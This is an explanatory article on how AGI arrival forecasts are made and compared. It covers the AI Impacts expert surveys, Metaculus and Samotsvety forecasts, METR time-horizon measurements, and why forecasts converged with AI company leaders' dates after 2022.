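# Which forecasters changed their AGI dates after 2023, and why the gap with AI company leaders narrowed

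## How AGI forecasts are made and compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. In 2022, forecasts of its arrival differed by decades. AI researchers surveyed that year gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by about 2060 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Several heads of AI companies spoke of AGI arriving in years rather than decades. The gap between independent forecasters and company leaders has since narrowed, though unevenly. How much of the narrowing is real depends on who is forecasting, what they mean by AGI and how they express the date.

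### Who makes the forecasts

Six groups publish AGI dates or something close to dates, and none is an obvious authority. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours reviewed most of the six in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and concluded that each kind of expert has a different weakness.

Company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else. 80,000 Hours counts them among the people who were most right about recent progress, though too optimistic. They also raise money on the promise of AGI, and most people who run such companies were optimistic about AI to begin with.

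AI researchers who publish at the main conferences understand the technology and mostly have less at stake in a particular date, but forecasting is a separate skill. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

Open forecasting platforms combine probability estimates from anyone who submits one. Metaculus, the largest for AGI dates, has a good record on near-term political and economic events. Its users compete for accuracy and the reputation it brings, so they have little reason to exaggerate. But its AGI question seems to attract people with an unusual interest in AI, as does Samotsvety, a small team of very successful forecasters.

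Superforecasters are people with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts, and some research panels poll them alongside subject experts. They too gain from being right. Most know less about AI than the experts do, and skill at predicting next year's election may not carry over to an unprecedented technology.

Timeline modellers feed measured trends into explicit models. The best-known group is the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. Modellers know the benchmarks in detail. Their reputations depend on scenarios they have already published, so they have some reason to defend old numbers. They also have some reason to correct those numbers quickly, because readers can check them.

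The last group is government reports, chiefly the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by many governments. It relies mainly on published evidence and requires agreement among a large and varied set of contributors, which probably makes it more likely to give ranges and scenarios than single years.

### One set of beliefs, several headline years

A forecaster usually spreads probability over many years, and the date in a headline is one point from that distribution. For example, a hypothetical forecaster, Mara, writes down her beliefs at the start of 2026.

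| By the end of | Mara's chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2032 | 25% |
| 2038 | 40% |
| 2045 | 50% |
| 2050 | 55% |
| 2100 | 80% |

Mara's *median date* is 2045, the year by which she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving. A *by-year forecast* fixes the year and gives the probability, such as her 25% chance of AGI by 2032. A *conditional forecast* depends on an assumption. Mara thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. If she assumes that it does, her median date becomes 2038, the year by which she had given AGI a 40% chance, half of the remaining 80%. A journalist could therefore report 2032, 2038 or 2045 without misquoting her.

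Forecasters attach other conditions too. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anyone who thinks a war or a pause is possible will give an earlier date under such a condition than without it.

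Survey respondents give different forecasts depending on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gave some researchers fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave others fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for years. The first group's forecast reached a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task in 34 years, and the second group's in 17. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weight the two equally in the published date.

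Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, average all the curves, and find the year when the average crosses 50%. That year can differ from the middle respondent's date, because someone who is sure that AGI is centuries away lowers the average in every year before then.

### What counts as AGI

The bigger problem is that people forecast different milestones, of which five kinds are common. The table's wording for non-physical work comes from FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a comparison of named forecasters by a company that sells AI forecasting tools.

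| Kind of milestone | Typical wording | What makes it harder or easier |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (Grace and colleagues) | Covers physical work; needs only feasibility, not adoption |
| Every occupation | Full automation of labor (FAOL): machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply (Grace and colleagues) | Covers physical work; also needs only feasibility |
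| Non-physical work | AI can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people (FutureSearch) | Needs no robots; "most" leaves out the hardest remainder |
| A list of tests | Four conditions that one system must meet (Metaculus, as described by 80,000 Hours) | Includes robotics; leaves out long projects and new scientific ideas |
| Automated AI research | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): roughly, a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human ones without AI (Lifland and colleagues) | Covers a single field |

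Machines that can do every task can also do every desk-bound task, so the wider milestone cannot be more likely than the narrower one by any given year, and its median date cannot be earlier. How much later it is depends on how long the tasks that are not desk-bound take to automate. In 2023 the surveyed researchers thought AI would need another 17 years before it could install the electrical wiring in a new house. A forecaster who agrees with them can expect AI to take over office work soon and still give a distant date for "every task".

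In the same survey, the median date by which machines could do every occupation was about 70 years later than the median date for every task. This is inconsistent, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues could not explain the difference. The occupation questions did not include an instruction to assume that science would continue undisrupted, and respondents had to think through particular jobs first (truck driver, surgeon, AI researcher), which may have brought obstacles to mind. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, though the wording ruled that out. Whatever the cause, a change of wording can shift a date by more than the 2022 gap between researchers and executives.

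Lists of tests are hard to rank by difficulty. 80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus list both too strict, because it requires robotics, and too lax, because a system could pass without being able to do most remote jobs. Automated AI research is narrower than the other milestones, but those who forecast it often expect it to speed up everything else. Turning a date for SAR into a date for "every task" therefore requires an assumption about how long the rest will take. Any chart that puts all the forecasters under a single definition will fit some of them poorly. FutureSearch made such a chart and conceded that for some forecasters this was "a bit of a stretch".

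### Dates and waiting times

Suppose an executive says every January that AGI is five years away. The predicted date then moves from 2027 in 2022 to 2031 in 2026. Over the same period, an academic predicts 2040 every year, so the predicted wait shrinks from eighteen years to fourteen. The gap between the two forecasts narrows from thirteen years to nine, even though each person has repeated the same forecast.

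The change in a forecast date equals the change in the predicted wait plus the years between forecasts. Grace (2022) reports that in 2016 researchers put HLMI at 2061, then 45 years away, and in 2022 they put it at 2059, 37 years away. (Small corrections later changed 2059 to 2060.) The wait fell by eight years, but six of those years had passed between the forecasts, so the date moved only two years earlier.

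A forecaster's date can also move later simply because time passes without AGI. Mara gave a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. If 2028 ends without it, she has to remove that 10% and scale up her remaining probabilities to total 100%. Her new median is 2050, the year in which her old table reaches 55%. That is five years later than her previous median, although she has learned only that AGI has not come yet. So a forecaster who keeps the same date for several years has become slightly more bullish.

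### The METR time horizon

Several of the groups rely on the *time horizon*, a measurement introduced in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, counted in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. It is also a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, as foxphilip notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

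The method starts with people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. A task of about an hour is to write a Python script that converts data between two formats, and an eight-hour one is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, and their average successful time (a geometric mean) became the task's length. Each AI then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

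p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, p is the AI's chance of success, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the AI succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter, so an AI with a 50% horizon of five hours has an 80% horizon of only about an hour.

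Time horizons measure the length of a task by how long a person would take, not by how long an AI works on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person. The human times are those of a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, and someone who knows the code would be quicker.

The horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for the company's o3, from 2025. On average the frontier horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, and the 80% version doubled at nearly the same rate. Forecasters extrapolate this *doubling time*, and small disagreements about it lead to large ones about dates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with 228 tasks, gave a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period but only 89 days since 2024. It put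 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Five more doublings would bring that to a working month, 167 hours. This would take two years and eight months at the slower rate and less than fifteen months at the faster one.

The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than the length of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Changing the tasks affects the doubling time more. METR's revision cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The longest horizons are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66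 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models do worse on tasks whose answers a program can't check. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot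 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The main dispute in turning the trend into an AGI date is therefore how well benchmark horizons represent real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The comparison is indirect, because Naam inferred the METR-style estimates from a general index of AI capability. If the factor of 33 is right and performance on real work improves as fast as on the benchmark, the gap is only about five doublings, or eighteen months at the current pace. Naam argues that performance on real work improves more slowly, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated trend. If so,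 the AGI date would be delayed by much more than eighteen months.

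## AI researchers: the 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveys

AI researchers brought their forecasts forward sharply in 2023, two years before METR introduced the time horizon. The figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The year by which researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 in the summer 2022 survey to 2047 in the October 2023 survey. The change is probably real, but the year itself is much less reliable because it depends on how AI Impacts worded the question and averaged the answers.

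### Who answered

For the 2022 round, AI Impacts randomly selected about half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences. It emailed those whose addresses it could find, about 4,271 people. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 of them (17%) replied between June and August, some only in part.

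The 2023 round was much larger. AI Impacts added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). It found 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 didn't work. In a pilot, it offered $50 to about a thousand researchers and nothing to another thousand. Those offered money replied more often, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. By October 24, 2,778 people had answered at least one question, 15% of those with a working address.

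With a response rate of 15%, the results could be quite biased. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who led all four rounds, replies that a survey with more than 20,000 invitations should expect a rate of about 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 got 4%. AI Impacts' invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. In 2024 AI Impacts also gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only twelve used it, and two objected to the consequences they expected from such research.

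Grace wrote most of this to defend the survey's results on extinction risk, and some of it has little bearing on dates. The most useful evidence on dates concerns where researchers studied. Those with an undergraduate degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average person AI Impacts contacted, and Grace and colleagues found that they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date. But a bias that stayed the same between surveys would distort both dates without creating a thirteen-year difference between them.

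AI Impacts showed most respondents only a random subset of the questions. The HLMI question received 1,714 answers in 2023, and the FAOL question received 774. AI Impacts calculates that on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, though some critics took the smaller numbers to mean that people had skipped questions.

In a second random split, AI Impacts gave respondents either the fixed-probabilities or the fixed-years version of the question. The fixed years were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead for HLMI, but 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL. The mismatch began as a mistake in an early round, and AI Impacts has kept it so that the rounds stay comparable.

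### How the answers become one year

Suppose two researchers, Ines and Paul, answer the fixed-probabilities version of the question in 2023. Ines gives HLMI a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 23. Paul gives the same probabilities for 16, 50 and 117 years, which are about five times as long.

The curve that Grace and colleagues fit to each person's answers is a gamma curve, which starts at zero, rises toward 100% and has two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale. A shape of 2 fits both Ines and Paul almost exactly. With that shape, the chance that HLMI has arrived within t years is

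F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ)e^(−t/θ)

where the scale θ is 6 years for Ines and 30 for Paul. The next step is to average the two probabilities at every point in time.

| Years after 2023 | Ines | Paul | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 4% | 27% |
| 20 | 85% | 14% | 49% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 61% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 50% | 75% |

Finally, Grace and colleagues find the year when the average reaches 50%. In this example, that takes just over 20 years, which gives 2043. This is earlier than 2053, the midpoint between Ines's median of 2033 and Paul's of 2073, because Ines is close to certain by the 2040s and her curve supplies 42 of the 50 percentage points.

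This makes the combined date much more sensitive to Ines than to Paul. If she halves all her waits, her median falls by five years and the combined wait drops from 20 years to 13. If Paul instead doubles his, his median rises by fifty years and the combined wait rises only to 26. So a thirteen-year fall in the published date doesn't mean the typical researcher's forecast moved by thirteen years. Some of the fall could come from people who already expected HLMI early and now expect it even earlier.

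Averaging the years directly would be worse, because a few people answer "never" or name enormous numbers. Adamczewski (2024) reexamined the raw answers from 2023 in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among people who named the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the median was 20 years and the mean was 1,310.

### How far the dates moved

In the published forecast, the time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 37 years in the 2022 survey to 24 years in the 2023 survey. The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance moved only two years, from 2029 to 2027.

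The forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) fell by 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2164 to 2116. Grace and colleagues report that the date had been 2136 in 2016, so the net change since then was only 20 years. Because the date moved so far in both directions, respondents probably hold these opinions loosely.

If a company leader had named 2030 in both years, the gap between that leader and the researchers would have shrunk from 30 years to 17 on the HLMI question, and from 134 years to 86 on the FAOL question. The researchers' forecasts moved a long way toward 2030 but remained far from it on both questions.

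Forecasts for individual tasks changed less. Of the 32 tasks that AI Impacts included in both years, 21 had earlier dates and 11 had later ones, and the average change was one year. The change was small partly because the dates had less room to move. In 2023 researchers gave 33 of the full list of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The comparison with 2016 gives less support to the idea of steady acceleration, since 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare now had later dates. Some of that shift would be expected in any forecast as years pass without the event happening.

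Forecasts for whole occupations changed more. The dates for all four occupations that AI Impacts included moved earlier, and it noted that the date for fully automating the job of AI researcher became 25 years earlier.

It is a little odd that forecasts for the listed tasks moved by one year on average while the forecast for "every task" moved by thirteen. Researchers may have changed their minds about how much harder the unlisted tasks are than the listed ones. Or, because the HLMI question is much vaguer, the answers to it may reflect mood as well as evidence. The large swings in FAOL forecasts make the second explanation hard to dismiss.

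### Whether the change is real

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the 2022 and 2023 answers. Grace and colleagues compared them using Yuen's test, which compares averages after setting aside the most extreme answers. If researchers' views hadn't changed, a difference at least as large as the one for HLMI would turn up about once in 10,000 samples (p = .0001). For FAOL, it would be about once in 200 (p = .0052). Grace and colleagues ran the test only on answers from people who got the fixed-probabilities version.

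The four extra venues don't seem to explain the change either. AAAI and IJCAI cover a wider range of AI than NeurIPS and ICML, so newcomers with different views could have shifted the average. But where Grace and colleagues checked, the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

The form of the question strongly affects the date, but probably not the direction of the change. In 2023 the fixed-years group gave a wait of 34 years for HLMI, still shorter than the 37 years that both groups combined gave in 2022. The fixed-years version has produced later dates than the other version in every round, so the fixed-years estimate probably fell by more than three years.

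A remaining weakness is that AI Impacts drew a new sample for each round, so the published comparison is between two groups of researchers rather than the same people at two times. In 2022 AI Impacts also tried to follow individuals over time by contacting everyone who had completed certain earlier surveys. A similar panel across 2022 and 2023 would show whether many researchers changed their forecasts a little or a few changed them a lot, which the averages can't show.

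An earlier poll had already produced a date around the 2040s. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll of experts from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The poll reached a different group of people in a different way, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they make the 2023 result look less unusual. The AI Impacts respondents of 2016 and 2022 had given later dates than that earlier group.

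### HLMI, FAOL and a single date of 2073

The nearly seventy-year difference between HLMI and FAOL is a bigger problem for the headline date than anything in the previous section. A large difference also appears in the raw answers, before anyone fits a curve. Adamczewski reports that in the fixed-probabilities version, the median respondent put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away and of FAOL 70 years away. In the fixed-years version, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years and FAOL a 10% chance within 50.

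Adamczewski also found that researchers' FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 form two large clusters, one with probabilities near zero and the other with probabilities near one. An average of 50% for either year would therefore match almost nobody's forecast.

Adamczewski argues that HLMI and FAOL are two wordings of the same question and that the survey should have a single headline result. To get one, Adamczewski pooled the answers with equal weight on each question, used the median of the curves instead of their average, and replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three of a person's answers. The result is a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

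The flexible curves make little difference to the aggregate forecast, although some of the original fits were poor. A gamma curve can match two arbitrary answers but not three. One researcher had given a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Such errors mostly disappear in a large group. The choice between mean and median matters more, especially for late dates. The original method, which uses the mean, put the 80% date for FAOL at 2843, because a minority who think it extremely distant keep the average probability below 80% until then.

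The 50% date is so much later than 2047 because it pools the answers about tasks with those about occupations, and the argument for pooling is fairly good. Grace and colleagues already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which differ by a factor of two for no defensible reason. If averaging over that difference is acceptable, it is hard to see why averaging over the difference between tasks and occupations would not be. Reporting the results separately also lets readers choose which date to cite. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates.

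But if some people who answered the FAOL question were thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, the pooled date of 2073 averages the dates of two different events. Some evidence also suggests that the HLMI answers are closer to what researchers believe about the technology. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median remaining time would be 19 years, which is much closer to the 24-year wait for HLMI than to the 93-year wait for FAOL. The question covered only each researcher's own area, though, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the median one.

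Adamczewski has only "moderate" confidence that pooling is an improvement and "very low" confidence in using the median. AI Impacts published the reanalysis on its website and planned to use the new code for future rounds. But in the journal version of October 2025, Grace and colleagues kept the original method and reported the two dates separately. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace concedes that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. Grace argues that policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed researchers are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is in charge.

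The dispute affects the size of the remaining gap more than whether the gap narrowed. Adamczewski reanalysed only the 2023 data, but both HLMI and FAOL had moved earlier since 2022, so a pooled date would very likely have moved earlier too. The researchers' HLMI date is 17 years later than the imaginary executive's date of 2030, and their pooled date is 43 years later. Adamczewski would rather not use a single year, and the spread of answers supports this. The middle half of researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048.

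### ChatGPT and GPT-4 as causes

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, between the two surveys. Their timing supports them as an explanation for the shift in the HLMI date, which moved by one year from 2016 to 2022 and by thirteen years in the following fourteen months.

The changes across milestones also roughly fit the idea that language models changed researchers' minds. Grace and colleagues ranked the milestones by how much earlier their predicted dates had moved. Among the nearer ones, writing a bestselling novel came first, followed by translating a newly found language, working as a retail salesperson and winning the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. Writing simple Python code was close behind. Driving a truck, folding laundry, assembling LEGO and playing StarCraft were near the bottom. One exception is writing a high-school history essay,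 which ranked low although ChatGPT could already do it. Researchers may have expected it so soon in 2022 that its date had little room to move.

However, in those fourteen months Google and Anthropic also released their own chatbots, many well-known researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Some researchers might have changed their forecasts because GPT-4 solved a problem that had looked years away, and others because respected colleagues had started to say that AGI was close. The survey has no comparison group of researchers who hadn't heard of ChatGPT, so it can't separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the attention it received. The difference matters because a researcher who has only adopted the opinions in the news adds no independent evidence about when AGI will arrive.

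Two other results suggest that researchers had not simply watched AI speed up. AI Impacts asked them whether their own area had progressed faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. The share who said the second half rose only slightly, from 56% in 2022 to 60% in 2023, and was still below the 67% of 2016. Researchers also hardly changed their views about what would follow HLMI. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of it, and a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession by then.

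The most likely explanation is still that language models caused much of the change, directly or through the public reaction to them. Most researchers in the sample didn't work on GPT-4, and it could have surprised them even if they noticed no change in their own specialty.

### The 2024 survey and later ones

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers, but didn't publish the results until September 2026. One forecast can be compared directly with the 2023 survey, in which researchers expected AI to take another 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median forecast in December 2024 was about 2054. AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026.

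Forecasts for this mathematics milestone were no longer getting earlier, and had even become slightly later, at the end of a year in which AI became much better at mathematics. A difference of a few years on a single question could easily be noise, and it doesn't show whether the HLMI and FAOL dates also stood still. But it is evidence against assuming that researchers' forecasts kept moving at the 2023 pace. At that pace, the HLMI date would have reached the early 2030s by the end of 2024, and nothing in the mathematics forecast suggests a change that large.

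The delay in publication kept the older numbers in circulation. In April 2026, two and a half years after the fieldwork, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still gave 2047 as the result of the most recent large expert survey. It also said the FAOL date was later because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the wording of the question excluded deployment. The 2047 date is best read as the view of researchers in October 2023, who had seen GPT-4 but not the reasoning models and coding agents that came later.

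More recent surveys of researchers have mostly dealt with other questions. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes one from the autumn of 2026 in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions are too different to measure a trend, and people can want a slowdown whether they expect AGI in five years or in thirty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts made in the spring of 2026, but from a smaller panel of experts and for different milestones.

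## Open forecasting platforms: Metaculus and Samotsvety

Most of the fall in AGI dates on Metaculus came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In the spring of that year, the median forecast on the platform's stricter AGI question was 2057. By 31 October, it was about 2040. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed that summer still gave a date of 2060. The Metaculus median later fell to 2030, rose to 2033 during 2025, and returned to 2030 by December 2026.

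### From individual forecasts to one date

On a Metaculus date question, each user spreads probability over the possible dates, as Mara did. Metaculus combines these forecasts into one community distribution, giving more weight to recent ones, and uses the median as the headline date. The site also shows the 25th and 75th percentile dates. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* points out that the site is not a prediction market, so these dates don't come from trading.

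Metaculus has used a formula that gives newer forecasts much more weight. It numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest and weights forecast n in proportion to e^√n. The strict question has about 1,900 forecasters, so the newest 60 forecasts carry about half of the total weight, and the newest 100 carry about 70%. Those 60 could come from newcomers or from regulars who have just changed their numbers. A few dozen people reacting to the news can therefore move the headline date by years, even if the other 1,800 don't update their forecasts.

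### The two questions

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked users in January 2020 to date a fairly modest kind of AGI. According to the question text in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a single system must meet four conditions, each easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots that judges mistake for people;
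- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

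The system must also be "unified", so a developer can't combine four specialised programs. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or name the objects on the screen while it plays a video game.

Seven months later, Barnett (2020) added a stricter question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which also has four conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it, and it must answer questions well across many fields. It must also solve job-interview programming problems and show robotic skill, such as by assembling a model car from written instructions.

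Each question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that they have one. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The prediction market Manifold has a copy of the strict question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which lists the vote as a separate, third way to resolve it. The official date is the day the system was first publicly described, so if a panel decided in 2027 that a system announced in 2026 qualified, the date would be in 2026.

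Neither question has resolved. Metaculus still listed both as open on 26 October 2026, and the strict one had a live estimate in early December. The weak question has a new title, but its conditions appear unchanged, because the ones people were debating in 2026 match the 2023 text.

### The dates since 2020

The table combines dated copies of the question pages, including one kept by Longterm Wiki, with figures from 80,000 Hours and from The Decoder's spring 2023 news report, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

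| Forecast made | Weak question | Strict question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | about 2070 | The Decoder (weak), 80,000 Hours (strict) |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | about 2040 | Metaculus |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| January and February 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 | Metaculus (weak), Metaculus (strict) |
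| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 5 September 2025 | April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 13 October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 | Barnett's question page |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony's question page |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |
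| Early December 2026 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |

The earliest figures are not very reliable, because only about 20 people had answered the weak question in early 2020. The medians also hide a lot of disagreement. In October 2026, the middle half of the distribution for the strict question still ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

The gap between the forecast on the strict question and the date given by an executive who named 2030 throughout fell from 27 years in the spring of 2022 to ten that October, and to less than two a year after the starting point. It is now close to zero, and the strict question's milestone includes robotics.

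### The fall of 2022

Between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023, the strict median fell by about 26 years and the weak one by about 17. Roughly two thirds of the strict fall and at least four fifths of the weak one had happened by 31 October 2022, before ChatGPT or GPT-4 was released, so neither model can explain most of the change. The Decoder suggested recent advances in language models as the likely cause and mentioned GPT-4, and it may be right about language models in general.

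In *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, commenters looked for an earlier cause. A plot there shows the strict median date drifting later throughout 2021 and then dropping steeply. One commenter was puzzled that the forecasts had moved later in a year full of results showing that larger models work better. The drop seemed to start in December 2021, before the obvious candidates for its cause came out in the spring of 2022. These included Google's language model PaLM and DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm.

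Others replied that the data were too noisy to identify a month, and that December might not be significant. The Decoder's figures support them. If the strict median was still around 2057 in the spring of 2022, most of the drop came during or after that spring's releases. Gato was also unusually relevant to the two questions, which require one system to do many things. The case for the spring releases is therefore decent, though it rests on timing alone.

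The same discussion shows why extrapolating such a series in a straight line is unreliable. A line fitted to all the strict forecasts fell by 5.5 years a year, and the forecast date would have matched the current date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to the forecasts since 2022 fell by 16 years a year and gave 31 October 2023. Both dates passed without a system that met the conditions.

The forecasts may also have changed because different people were making them. The weak question had 747 forecasters by the spring of 2023. People who join a forecasting site because AI is in the news probably expect AGI sooner than existing members do, and the newest forecasts get the most weight. The choice of forecaster clearly matters on this question, since superforecasters who answered a version of the strict question in 2022 gave far later dates. Forecasts from a group whose membership stayed the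 same would help test this explanation.

### Samotsvety

In late 2022, members of Samotsvety, a small team of successful forecasters, gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. They met again on 21 January 2023, after the research group Epoch asked for an update. Samotsvety (2023) reports that almost the same people took part. Eight of them submitted forecasts, which averaged 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

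The old and new forecasts share only one year, 2100, but a straight line between the new figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about 50% by 2042, compared with 32% by late 2042 in the old forecast. The group's membership barely changed, so new recruits can't explain this rise of about 18 percentage points in a few months.

The team's average median date was 2041. Six of the eight individual medians fell between 2034 and 2039, and the other two, 2050 and 2060, raised the average. Two members gave no date for a 90% chance of AGI because they thought a catastrophe might prevent it from ever arriving.

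Samotsvety gives several reasons for the change. Its members had spent more time on the arguments, including how far to distrust them, since people who worry about AI hear a skewed selection. Some still put substantial weight on general rules that estimate the chance of a breakthrough from how long people have tried without success. But overall, they now relied more on imagining AI progress year by year, with explicit chances of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. They had also used the latest systems extensively, seen new applications built on them, and read that Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI.

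Only the last few of these reasons are new evidence about AI. Time spent thinking and a different method could have changed the forecasts even if no company had released anything. Samotsvety's change does show that experienced forecasters were moving in the same direction as Metaculus without a change of membership. But it can't show what caused the Metaculus fall before October, because the January meeting took place about seven weeks after ChatGPT came out.

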